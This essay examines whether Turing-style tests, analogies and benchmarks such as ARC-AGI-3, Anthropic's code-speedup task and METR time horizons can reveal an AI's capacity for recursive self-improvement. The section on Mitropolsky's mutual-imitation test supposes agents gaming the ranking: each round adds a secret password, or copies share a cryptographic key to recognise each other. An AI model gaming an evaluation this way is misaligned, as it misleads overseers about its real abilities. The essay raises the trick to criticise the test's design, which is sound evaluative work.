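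The result also doesn't refute Korb, who was writing about a "genuine" Turing test and could reasonably reply that such a test has to be longer and more searching than eight messages. Rapaport (2026) notes that some people still deny that language models have passed the test. He argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent. That view doesn't carry over to self-improvement, because whether an edit makes a program faster doesn't depend on how intelligent people think the editor is.

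### The argument from imitation to an intelligence explosion

In 2010, long before any language model passed a Turing test, a member of LessWrong claimed that a machine which could barely pass one against a five-year-old would have enormous power to improve itself, because it would also have all the normal powers of a computer and so be superhuman in some respects. Another member replied that self-improvement requires deep understanding. A fairly bright AI, this member argued, might be able to replace one module, such as its routine for factoring numbers, with a faster one, but that is a long way from redesigning itself.

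The reply seems right. A five-year-old at a computer has access to the same two sets of abilities, and no five-year-old has ever used a computer to design a better one. A single machine might combine the abilities more effectively, but calculating quickly wouldn't enable it to work out which calculations to do.

A later argument on the forum is much stronger because it makes the machine imitate an AI expert. The interrogator is one of the people who built the machine, and can ask about AI in as much detail as they like. A machine that passed would almost certainly be able to start an intelligence explosion. Passing for an ordinary person is easier, but perhaps not by much, since the brains of AI experts have much the same architecture as everyone else's. The argument has three premises:

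1. A machine that can convince its builders, under detailed questioning, that it is a fellow AI expert can do AI research.
2. A machine that can pass for an ordinary person is only a small step away from one that can pass for an AI expert.
3. A machine that can do AI research as well as a human expert can start an intelligence explosion.

If all three are true, a machine that passes an ordinary Turing test is close to being able to start an explosion.

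### Whether talking like an expert shows research skill

The Feigenbaum test, proposed by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum in 2003, is a version of the Turing test in which a machine has to imitate an expert in a particular field, such as chemistry. If the field is AI and the human witness is a researcher, the machine can no longer safely answer every hard question with "no idea". A stricter version would use several interrogators from different fields, each of whom decides what kind of person the machine has to imitate. Engineers would then find it harder to prepare the machine for one narrow subject.

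People already rely on a similar test when they hire researchers. A candidate who can discuss the details of training a model for three hours can usually train one, because hardly anyone picks up that much detail without doing some of the work. But a language model learns from what other people have written about their work, so it can learn to talk about experiments without having run one.

For example, suppose that 80% of the people who can do AI research pass an interview, along with 5% of those who can't. If one candidate in ten is capable, a pass raises the probability that a candidate can do the work from 10% to 64%. Now suppose that the candidates are language models and that 60% of the incapable ones pass. The same interview then raises the probability from 10% to only 13%. (These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

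More detailed questions would help only up to a point. The interrogator can easily check answers that researchers already know, but those answers are also the most likely to be in the training text. If the machine suggests something new, the interrogator can judge whether it sounds plausible, but many plausible ideas fail, and finding out whether one works usually means running an experiment.

In the *General intelligence test* discussion, one participant asked whether the Turing test already covers practical problems, since people can discuss them in conversation. The reply was that describing an action as well as a human is often much easier than performing it as well, with movement as the example. The gap between describing and performing is smaller for AI research than for catching a ball, because much of the research consists of writing code. The interrogator could paste a slow program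 into the conversation, ask for a faster one and time the result. The evidence would then come from the timing, whether or not the reply sounded human.

Having to sound human may even hide a machine's research skill. A machine that returned a flawless thousand-line program in two seconds would fail the Feigenbaum test. To pass, it would have to wait and perhaps add a few mistakes. Because a machine can fail by being too good at the work, failing is also poor evidence that it lacks the skill. Now that AI agents write whole research papers, testers can avoid this problem by looking at the work itself.

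### How far an ordinary person is from an expert

The claim that ordinary people are close to experts is reasonable as a claim about brains. Most of the difference between a bus driver and an AI researcher presumably comes from what they have learned. If a machine thinks roughly like a bus driver, it could probably learn to do AI research.

A machine might also pass by a method that is very unlike human thinking and doesn't extend to harder problems. The LessWrong member who made the argument recognised this possibility but found it hard to believe. Something similar had already happened in chess, though. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, because any program that good would have general intelligence. In 1997, Deep Blue, a computer that only played chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

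Language models complicate the comparison between ordinary people and experts. Their training text includes both slang and technical papers, and users can prompt them for either style, so the step from ordinary to expert conversation may well be small for them. Ordinary conversation may even be the harder of the two, since too much knowledge was one of the things that gave models away in Jones and Bergen's experiment.

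This supports the second premise only by weakening the first. If passing for an expert means talking like one, language models may be close to it, but this is poor evidence that they can do research. If it means being able to do the research, then passing for an expert shows that ability by definition, but passing for an ordinary person no longer suggests that a machine is close. People who talk like experts can generally do the research, so the argument works reasonably well for a machine that thinks as people do. But an interrogator can't establish that a machine thinks this way just by talking to it.

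### Whether one researcher is enough

A machine that can do AI research as well as one of its builders might not start an intelligence explosion, since no human AI researcher has started one. People can also pass the Turing test, but they don't rapidly redesign their own brains. Yampolskiy's Munchausen obstacle, that a system may be too complex to understand itself, could similarly limit a machine's ability to improve itself.

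Some LessWrong members replied that a machine that passes must be strictly superior to a human, because it has all the abilities of a human plus the speed and accuracy of a computer. Others pointed out that a person with a pocket calculator already has a similar combination. A better reply is that if humans can build a machine as intelligent as a human, then that machine should, with enough attempts, be able to build one that is slightly more intelligent.

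But building the first machine took far more than one human. Large teams develop today's language models, using decades of earlier research and huge amounts of computing power. If a company has 1,000 researchers, a machine as good as one of them adds 0.1% to the research staff. That might speed up progress a little, but not enough to count as an explosion.

A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *Open Thread, August 2010* (2010), set a much higher bar, arguing that a machine can't completely replace human programmers until it is smarter than the smartest humans in every relevant sense. They expected this, if it ever happened, to follow a long process in which people use AI to create successive generations of improved tools. If recursive self-improvement can include people working with their tools, it doesn't require complete replacement, and that process could be a slow case of it.

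The best reason to think a machine researcher could achieve more than a human one is that people can copy it and run it faster. One LessWrong member imagined the equivalent of a million scientists, each working at 1,000 times human speed with no coordination or motivation problems, which would amount to a billion years of human research every year.

The real gain would be much smaller. Suppose a project takes a human researcher a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments to run. An AI working 1,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in just over four hours. The experiments would still take six months, so the project would take about half as long. A million copies could run more experiments at once, but both the copies and the experiments need computers. The member who suggested the million scientists later admitted to assuming unlimited hardware. The copies might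 also keep having the same ideas, as Salvaggio argued about agents in a self-improvement loop.

Each discovery may also take more effort than the last. Another member noted that a single chemist could discover an element in the 1850s, whereas even minor papers can now require many people and a lot of resources. Even a million copies might not improve fast enough to make up for this, and a Turing test can't show whether they would, however good the interrogator is.

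Programs that can't pass for a human can also be copied; anybody can make a million copies of ELIZA, for example. Copying multiplies whatever research skill a system has, so the case for an intelligence explosion still depends on showing that one copy can do useful research.

A commenter in *General intelligence test* doubted that an algorithm able to pass for an average human would be powerful enough to start an intelligence explosion. The commenter also considered a test in which a machine must convince the best AI researchers that it is one of them, but thought people would probably recognise a machine that passed "just by looking out the window". This assumes that the explosion would be fast. If the first machine researchers sped up progress by only a few per cent, the effect would not be obvious and people would still need a good test.

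### Machines that imitate each other

Mitropolsky (2026) proposes a more general Turing test in *What is Intelligence?*, a post on the blog of the Poggio laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Any system can be the interrogator or the imitator, so the test doesn't need a human.

Take two AI models, A and B. One copy of B acts as the interrogator. There is an equal chance that it will talk to another copy of B or to A pretending to be B, and it has to guess which. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if:

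P(B guesses correctly) ≤ 1/2 + ε

Here ε is a small margin whose value Mitropolsky leaves open. If humans take the place of B, this is very close to the ordinary Turing test. A counts as strictly more intelligent than B if A can pass for B but B can't pass for A. The reasoning is that A can then do everything B can, at least as far as B can tell, while B can't do everything A can.

Mitropolsky hopes that AI models could use this test to improve themselves. He expects it to become more useful as models learn about it, because they will get better at questioning and imitating each other, whereas ordinary benchmarks become less useful as their questions and answers enter training data. If developers wanted each model to rank above the last, they would be under constant pressure to build models that can do everything their predecessors could and a bit more.

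A ranking like this should be transitive, so that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can pass for C. Mitropolsky proves this only under restrictive conditions. The agents must sometimes ask each other to imitate a third agent, and the earlier conversation must not affect the imitation. The interrogator must also be able to consult a separate copy of itself.

In the proof, B interrogates A and asks it to imitate C. A's imitation of C must look the same to B as B's own, or B would notice the difference. The two imitations must also look the same to C. Otherwise, B could have a copy of itself play C, show it both imitations and use its reaction to tell them apart. Since B can pass for C, A can too. Mitropolsky acknowledges that the proof is slightly informal, because it assumes that agents will do some of the things they *could* do to win.

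He also assumes that any two agents are comparable, but his definition doesn't guarantee this. Suppose A and B each have a different secret password and begin every interrogation by asking for it. Neither can pass for the other, so they aren't comparable.

Passwords are also a serious problem if the test is used for self-improvement. Suppose the next version of the coding agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks is identical except that it has a secret password. The new version can pass for the old one by acting as if it had no password, but the old version can't pass for the new one because it doesn't know the password. The new version is therefore strictly more intelligent by Mitropolsky's definition, though it still solves only 40 tasks. An agent could add another password in every round and climb the ranking indefinitely without getting better at anything useful. If a self-improvement loop rewarded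 agents for their position in the ranking, this trick would probably be much easier to discover than a real improvement.

Mitropolsky mentions a possible extension in which the imitator questions a copy of the other agent before the test. This might expose a simple password, but it wouldn't stop two copies that share a secret key from using standard cryptography to recognise each other without revealing the key.

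The definition also ignores how much time and computing power an agent uses. If a new version gave the same answers as the old one with a tenth of the computing power, the two would normally rank as equals. Yet that saving would be one of the more useful improvements an AI researcher could make, since the same hardware could then do ten times as much work.

The test could be more helpful for checking whether a self-improving agent has lost any abilities. If the new version can pass for the old one after extensive questioning, it has probably kept the abilities that the old version's questions covered. A tester would still have to give both versions the same improvement task to find out whether the new one is better at making improvements. Mitropolsky's group is testing leading models against each other, but his post reports no results.

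## The analogies and how much they prove

People often argue about self-improving AI by comparing it with something familiar, such as a bird, a pocket calculator, a nuclear reactor or an ape. A conclusion about the familiar thing carries over to AI only if AI shares whatever makes that conclusion true.

### Tests for flight

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French imagined a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flying is. A thrown pebble moves through the air, a balloon stays up and a penguin has wings and feathers, but they don't want to count any of these as flying. They give up on a definition and invent the Seagull Test. One radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks an inventor's machine. The machine passes if the philosophers can't tell which is which, whatever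 experiments they run.

In French's analogy, the seagull stands for a person, flight for intelligence and the radar for typed messages. French accepts that anything that passes the test can fly. But helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail, so the test detects only flight like a Nordic seagull's. Similarly, he argues, the Turing test detects only human intelligence, so failing it doesn't show that a machine lacks intelligence.

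Bayes' rule gives nearly the same answer. Suppose one system in ten is capable, only 5% of capable systems pass, and no incapable system does. Out of 1,000 systems, 995 fail, and 95 of those are capable, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is capable only from 10% to about 9.5%. An AI that improved itself in a way very unlike a human's could fail every imitation test, just as a jet would fail the test on the island.

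The analogy is less helpful for interpreting a pass, because the radar tracks flight itself, and anything that moves through the air exactly as a seagull does is flying. A Turing test records only conversation, so a closer comparison would be an island where the philosophers can't observe the machine's trip and have to judge whether it flew from its written account.

French also thought that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass. An interrogator could ask it to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, from 0 to 10 for plausibility, and compare the answer with those of people polled beforehand. The rating depends on faint associations with words like "ugly" and "blob", which French believed nobody could program in by hand. Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer without a body could answer such questions.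 French's prediction now looks doubtful, since language models learn many such associations from text, although the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment didn't ask a long series of such questions. Even if a model rated cereal names as people do, that would not be evidence of research skill.

Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, use flight to criticise imitation as a goal for AI research. Early designers of flying machines copied birds because they didn't know which features mattered, and some even added beaks. Progress came when engineers stopped copying birds. The Wright brothers worked separately on lift, power-to-weight ratio and control, using box kites and other devices that no bird has. People could recognise an airfoil in a gull's wing only after experiments with artificial wings had led to the idea. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest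 Blind Alley*, makes the same comparison and concludes that AI needs an account of intelligence that refers to neither humans nor machines, just as aerodynamics applies to both birds and aircraft.

In this analogy, birds correspond to human minds, aircraft to useful AI, and aerodynamics to a general theory of intelligence. Hayes and Ford expected a truly human-like program to be nearly useless. The advice to stop imitating looks weaker now, because language models are trained to imitate human writing on an enormous scale, by predicting text that people wrote, and the resulting systems can write working programs.

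The comparison also breaks down over measurement. Anyone on the beach could see whether the Wrights' machine had left the ground, but a rise in an agent's score doesn't show whether its improver has become any better. Testers could still split up the problem as the Wrights did, by measuring how well an agent proposes edits separately from how well it chooses between them.

### Adding without knowing how

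Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) describes people who add by instinct without knowing how. Experts have typed a table of sums for numbers up to 100 into their calculators. A calculator returns an error when asked for two hundred plus two hundred. The experts suggest storing more sums, letting the machine learn from the Web, training a neural network or waiting for faster computers. Yudkowsky argues that they are trying to work around their ignorance of the rule for addition.

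The sums stand for intelligent behaviour, and the rule stands for a theory of intelligence. The analogy is meant to show that nobody will build a general intelligence by collecting its outputs.

The calculator analogy is useful as advice about testing. Like Block's machine, the calculators only look up stored answers, but their table needs just 10,201 entries, and a single question outside its range is enough to show that they are doing so. The equivalent test for a self-improving agent would be to give it tasks larger than, or unlike, any its developers used in training.

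The parable is flawed as a claim about how to build AI. Its characters can add, and evolution produced that ability without any understanding of arithmetic. A training process might likewise find a rule its engineers don't know. Language models are neural networks that learn from text, much of it from the Web, so they combine two of the suggestions ridiculed in the parable. They can now do many things that nobody in 2007 knew how to program.

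*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that every frontier model's accuracy at adding whole numbers falls significantly as the number of digits grows. The parable is therefore partly right, because a model that gets short sums right may not have a rule that works for long ones. But trouble with long addition would rule out research mathematics for a person, whereas AI systems have won medals at international mathematics competitions and proved new technical lemmas. A coding agent can also write a one-line program to do the sum, so a test of unaided arithmetic would be weak evidence of how well it could improve software.

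### Chain reactions

The best-known analogies about self-improvement itself come from blog posts that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson exchanged in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, but Hanson doubted that one small project could leave the rest of the world behind.

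Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, an early type of reactor made from blocks of uranium and graphite. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split others. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one:

neutrons after n generations = starting neutrons × k^n

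If k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation, is 0.9, a burst of 100 neutrons leads to 90, then 81, and the reaction dies out after about 1,000 neutrons in all. If k is 1.1, the same burst leads to 110, then 121, and nearly 12,000 in the fiftieth generation. The first pile to sustain a reaction, built in Chicago in 1942, reached a k of only 1.0006, which was enough to double the number of neutrons roughly every two minutes. A slightly smaller pile would have looked almost identical, but its reaction would have died out.

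In the analogy with a nuclear pile, neutrons correspond to improvements, and k to the amount of further improvement that each one leads to. If the analogy holds, AI could improve slowly for years with a lot of human help, until one small change takes k above 1. Improvement would then accelerate without that help, just as the reaction in a pile above the threshold keeps growing without more bricks.

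The analogy's weak point is that neutrons are all alike and a pile's k stays steady enough to measure, while improvements vary in size and the easy ones tend to come first. The coding agent that gained 10, 6, 3 and then 1 point had ratios of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.33 between successive gains, so it has no single k. An AI's k might start at 1.2 and drop below 1 as good ideas ran out, in which case its progress would speed up for a while and then stall.

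### Apes, humans and the computer mouse

Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. To show how differently the two species have fared, Hall (2007) notes in *Self-improving AI* that there are about 100,000 chimpanzees in the world, and that as many humans are born in about eight hours. Neanderthals had brains 10% larger than ours, but by his account their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. Hall concludes that our ancestors crossed some mental watershed.

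Yudkowsky thinks the step from apes to humans suggests that a modest improvement in the design of a mind can have an enormous effect. If today's AI corresponds to the ape, a little more work might produce a system as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees.

Natural selection turned ape brains into human brains without any ape redesigning its own, and the process didn't get better at design as the brains improved. The case is therefore evidence that one series of changes had a large return, but much weaker evidence about recursion. It is also a single case, chosen because its outcome was so dramatic.

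One LessWrong member suggested why it may not happen again. The ape brain was already excellent at vision, movement and social life but had almost no symbolic thought, so adding that ability transformed it. Computers have handled symbols from the beginning, and researchers have worked on every other promising ability too, so there may be no such gap left. AI companies can also copy each other's ideas, whereas other species couldn't copy our ancestors' genes.

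The human analogy also suggests that a behavioural test could miss a capacity if it is run too early. People with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. A visitor who compared stone tools 100,000 years ago might have seen little difference between humans and Neanderthals, and would have had no reason to expect computers. The capacity was presumably already there, but human behaviour didn't reveal it until a huge number of people had built up knowledge over a long time.

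Hanson preferred an example from computing. He imagined UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and carry on in secret until it can take over the world economy. Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this in real life. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would help his team build better ones. Six years later the team showed about 1,000 computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had apparently not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

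The team stands for a small AI project. Hanson concludes that such a project is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else, because a good tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", by which he meant the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input or changes its structure. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, but a simple calculation shows what it might mean. Suppose an engineer spends 20% of the week handling text and the other 80% thinking, which a mouse doesn't speed up. A tool that reduced the text handling to nothing would raise the engineer's output by 25%, and improving the tool further would add nothing.

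A language model differs from a mouse because a better model may also do some of the thinking. Hanson's explanation could still apply, since improving AI may also take thousands of small insights from many people. The example also can't show how strong Engelbart's loop was, because the money ran out before anyone could see how far it would go.

### Programs that run out of steam

Some researchers called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because every early attempt to build one had got stuck at a disappointingly low level. Hall reports that people most often cited AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat that came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted before they too stalled. Supporters of this view also argued that chimpanzees learn a lot but will never build even a chimp-level AI, and that people don't go through runaway self-improvement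 either.

Hall agrees that the pattern holds for many particular machines but questions extending it to all possible ones. As a counter-analogy, he points out that no factory has ever reproduced itself, so someone who knew nothing about biology might conclude that self-reproduction is impossible, even though living cells do it. This is a fair reply to the argument from past failures, but it isn't evidence that a machine can improve itself without limit, because a cell that copies itself exactly hasn't improved anything. Hall makes a similar distinction when he says that people might build an AI as intelligent as they are, and it might build another, without either having any capacity for unlimited improvement.

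Hall finds the comparison with the scientific community persuasive. Individual scientists get set in their ways and eventually die, but the community as a whole has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If engineers can build a machine as capable as a research scientist, they can build a community of them. Hall therefore thinks unlimited self-improvement is possible, but that it would need many AIs at that level and take off more slowly than people feared.

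Science is a good precedent for continued improvement but a poor one for self-sustaining acceleration, because the number of scientists and their funding grew enormously over the same centuries. Hall's own forecast shows the risk of assuming that AI's weakest areas will stay weak. He expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. Programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs in which language models were useful.

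A LessWrong member later offered a more quantitative reason to expect slow progress. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points, so a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, adds only about ten times as many points as a single doubling. The member found similar patterns in Go, rocketry and animal brains, and concluded that an AI would need ever more resources for each further gain.

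Commenters pointed out that better algorithms can beat such trends. In 1977 mathematicians published a 129-digit number as a challenge, with an estimate that factoring it would take quadrillions of years. A team factored it in 1994, thanks partly to new algorithms. Another commenter cited a manufacturing rule that each doubling of output cuts costs by about the same percentage. If the cut is 20%, ten doublings reduce the cost by nearly 90%, a much better return than ten equal steps. It isn't obvious whether AI research should resemble chess or manufacturing.

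Even the right curve relating computing power to skill would describe only half of the loop. A forecast also requires an estimate of how quickly greater skill leads to the next doubling of effective computing power. With the same chess curve, skill would rise steadily if every doubling took a year, but faster and faster if each doubling took half as long as the one before.

### When a likeness counts as evidence

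Hanson and Yudkowsky ended up arguing about how to judge analogies. According to MinibearRex's summary of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2012), Yudkowsky holds that two things that look alike may work quite differently, so studying one helps to predict the other only if they are especially similar at a deep level. By this standard, the nuclear pile is a better analogy than it first appears. A reactor looks nothing like a computer program, but in both, the output of one round may cause the next.

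Hanson preferred to talk about abstractions, which leave out some details to bring out others, rather than analogies. A reader of his post *Abstraction, Not Analogy* thought the difference between the two was smaller than it sounded, because any new concept has to build on similarities with old ones. The reader ranked analogies based on how things act above those based on how they appear.

In the chapter *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson argued that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should check them on familiar cases, where they have plenty of data, before applying them to the distant future. By that standard, "recursivity" should first be tested on compilers, office software and factories. If people can't use it to predict which of those improved quickly, they shouldn't rely on it for superintelligent machines.

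Yudkowsky's reply, *Underconstrained Abstractions*, argues that several abstractions can fit the same history. Suppose the performance of some technology has doubled every ten years. One theory is that a doubling takes ten years of calendar time, and another is that it takes ten years of thinking by researchers. The historical record fits both, because human researchers have always thought at human speed. If AI researchers thought twice as fast, the first theory would still predict a doubling in ten years, but the second would predict a doubling in five years.

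Hanson's rule is useful because it eliminates abstractions that fail on familiar cases, but more than one may pass, and these can give different predictions about recursive self-improvement. Choosing between them requires changing the researcher and measuring the effect on the pace of research.

Analogies are still useful for suggesting what to try. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post *Failure By Analogy*, one commenter defended them as a "guess generator". Seeing birds flap their wings is a good reason to build a machine that flaps, provided the inventor then checks whether it flies. Similarly, the nuclear pile analogy suggests measuring how much further improvement each improvement brings, and the analogy with Engelbart's mouse suggests asking how much of the work the improved part does.

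Analogies can't show how strong the feedback is. Suppose an AI's first improvement is worth 10 points and each later one is k times as large as the one before. If k is 0.99, the gains total about 96 points after ten rounds and never exceed 1,000. If k is 1.01, they total about 105 points after ten rounds and grow without limit. No comparison with apes or aeroplanes is precise enough to distinguish 0.99 from 1.01. The Chicago physicists who built the first nuclear reactor measured its feedback by counting neutrons as they added each layer of bricks. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to compare successive versions on the same task.

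## Tests of general problem solving and AI research skill

Some testers compare AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, on the theory that a system that can learn anything quickly could also learn to do AI research. Others set AI research tasks, which measure research skill more directly, but most of these tests use only problems that a computer can mark.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

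A system can become good at a game because it learns quickly or because its developers gave it an enormous amount of practice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a test of intelligence has to separate these explanations. With unlimited training examples or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system highly skilled at almost any task they choose but helpless at anything new. Chollet therefore treated skill as a product of intelligence rather than as intelligence itself.

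Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a given range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far it has to generalise to handle the new tasks. Two programs might start with no knowledge of a new game and reach the same standard, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. A skill test would rank them equally, but by his definition the first is far more intelligent.

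Chollet turned the idea into a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The latest version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. As the ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. The player has to discover what the actions do and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another.

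The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI takes to complete it, compared with a typical successful human:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. The ratio of human to AI actions is capped at 1.15, so one lucky shortcut has little effect. Later levels carry more weight.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. This doesn't show what the average person can do. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

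The score covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts the AI's experience within a game but not its experience in training, which for a language model is vast. The foundation relies on new games to make that training experience useless. But while checking Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of ARC-AGI, it noticed that the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours correctly, although the prompt never explained the code. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI data. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The foundation therefore keeps 110 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

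A set of games may be too narrow a test even if it is kept completely secret. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test tied closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on private games with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another.

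ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table shows some of the scores at different settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

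| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

OpenAI had complained about the test set-up two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the history instead, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3% on the public games, up from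 13.3%.

This complaint seems fair. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a general-purpose memory doesn't tell a model how to play any particular game. The 99.9% is therefore probably the better measure of what Astra can do with a working memory, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other models. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

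OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark, meaning that it had practically reached the maximum score. The announcement quoted Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

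ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call Astra an AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a top score would not prove AGI. Unlike many real problems, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize is also considering how future benchmarks could test recursive self-improvement, which suggests that ARC-AGI-3 does not already test it.

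Still, the way Astra played is relevant to self-improvement. It invented a compact notation for recording a game's rules and its own plans. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote software tools for each game. For one maze game it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. A system that builds a tool and does better on later levels because of it has arguably improved itself, at least within that game. But the foundation was testing whether Astra could win, and did not compare Astra's skill at building tools before and after it had tools to use.

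### A research task with an automatic score

Testers can look for evidence of research skill by giving a model a small AI research task. *When AI builds itself* describes one such task, which Anthropic gives to every Claude model it releases. The model receives working code that trains a small AI model, and is told to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model can rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. Its score is the original running time divided by the new one.

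For example, suppose the original code takes 520 seconds (an invented figure). The model removes some repeated copying of data, which cuts the time to 260 seconds, for a score of 2. Its next change cuts the time to 130 seconds but makes the code fail a correctness check, so that version doesn't count. If it later produces a valid version that takes 10 seconds, it scores 52.

Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

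Anthropic warns against taking the 52 literally, because the possible speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was. If an expert had already got the example program down to 20 seconds, the same final version would score only 2. The increase from 3 to 52 is more informative, since both models started from the same code. But some of that increase might come from newer models having learned from other people's solutions, since speeding up the training of small language models is a popular public challenge.

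The comparison resembles the test for recursion described earlier, in which an old and a new version of a system do the same job. It is good evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4 at this kind of improvement. But Mythos Preview came from the joint work of Anthropic's staff, models and computers, not from Opus 4 improving itself. The test can't separate their contributions.

Researchers have built many other tests of this type. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. Another, PostTrainBench, measures how much an agent can improve a small language model in a fixed time.

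Automatic scoring can also work for projects that look much more like original research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the proportion they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves.

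That result is impressive, but humans chose the question and the scoring method, and they had made the problem unusually easy to measure. The agents' solution also did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products.

### Time horizons

Raw scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, would take a human expert. It then fits a curve that predicts how likely a model is to complete a task of a given length. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In simplified form, the curve is:

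P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on half of the two-hour tasks, 80% of the half-hour tasks and 20% of the eight-hour tasks. Because the horizon is measured in human time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, and may be unable to work usefully for two hours itself.

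Horizons have grown so rapidly that the longest ones are hard to measure. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in mid-2026, so it reported Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least" 16 hours. To estimate where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Suppose the only informative tasks left are five that take people 16 hours each, and b is again 1. A model that solves three of them has an estimated horizon of 24 hours. Solving one more raises the estimate to 64 hours.

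The choice of tasks affects estimates of shorter time horizons too. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed.

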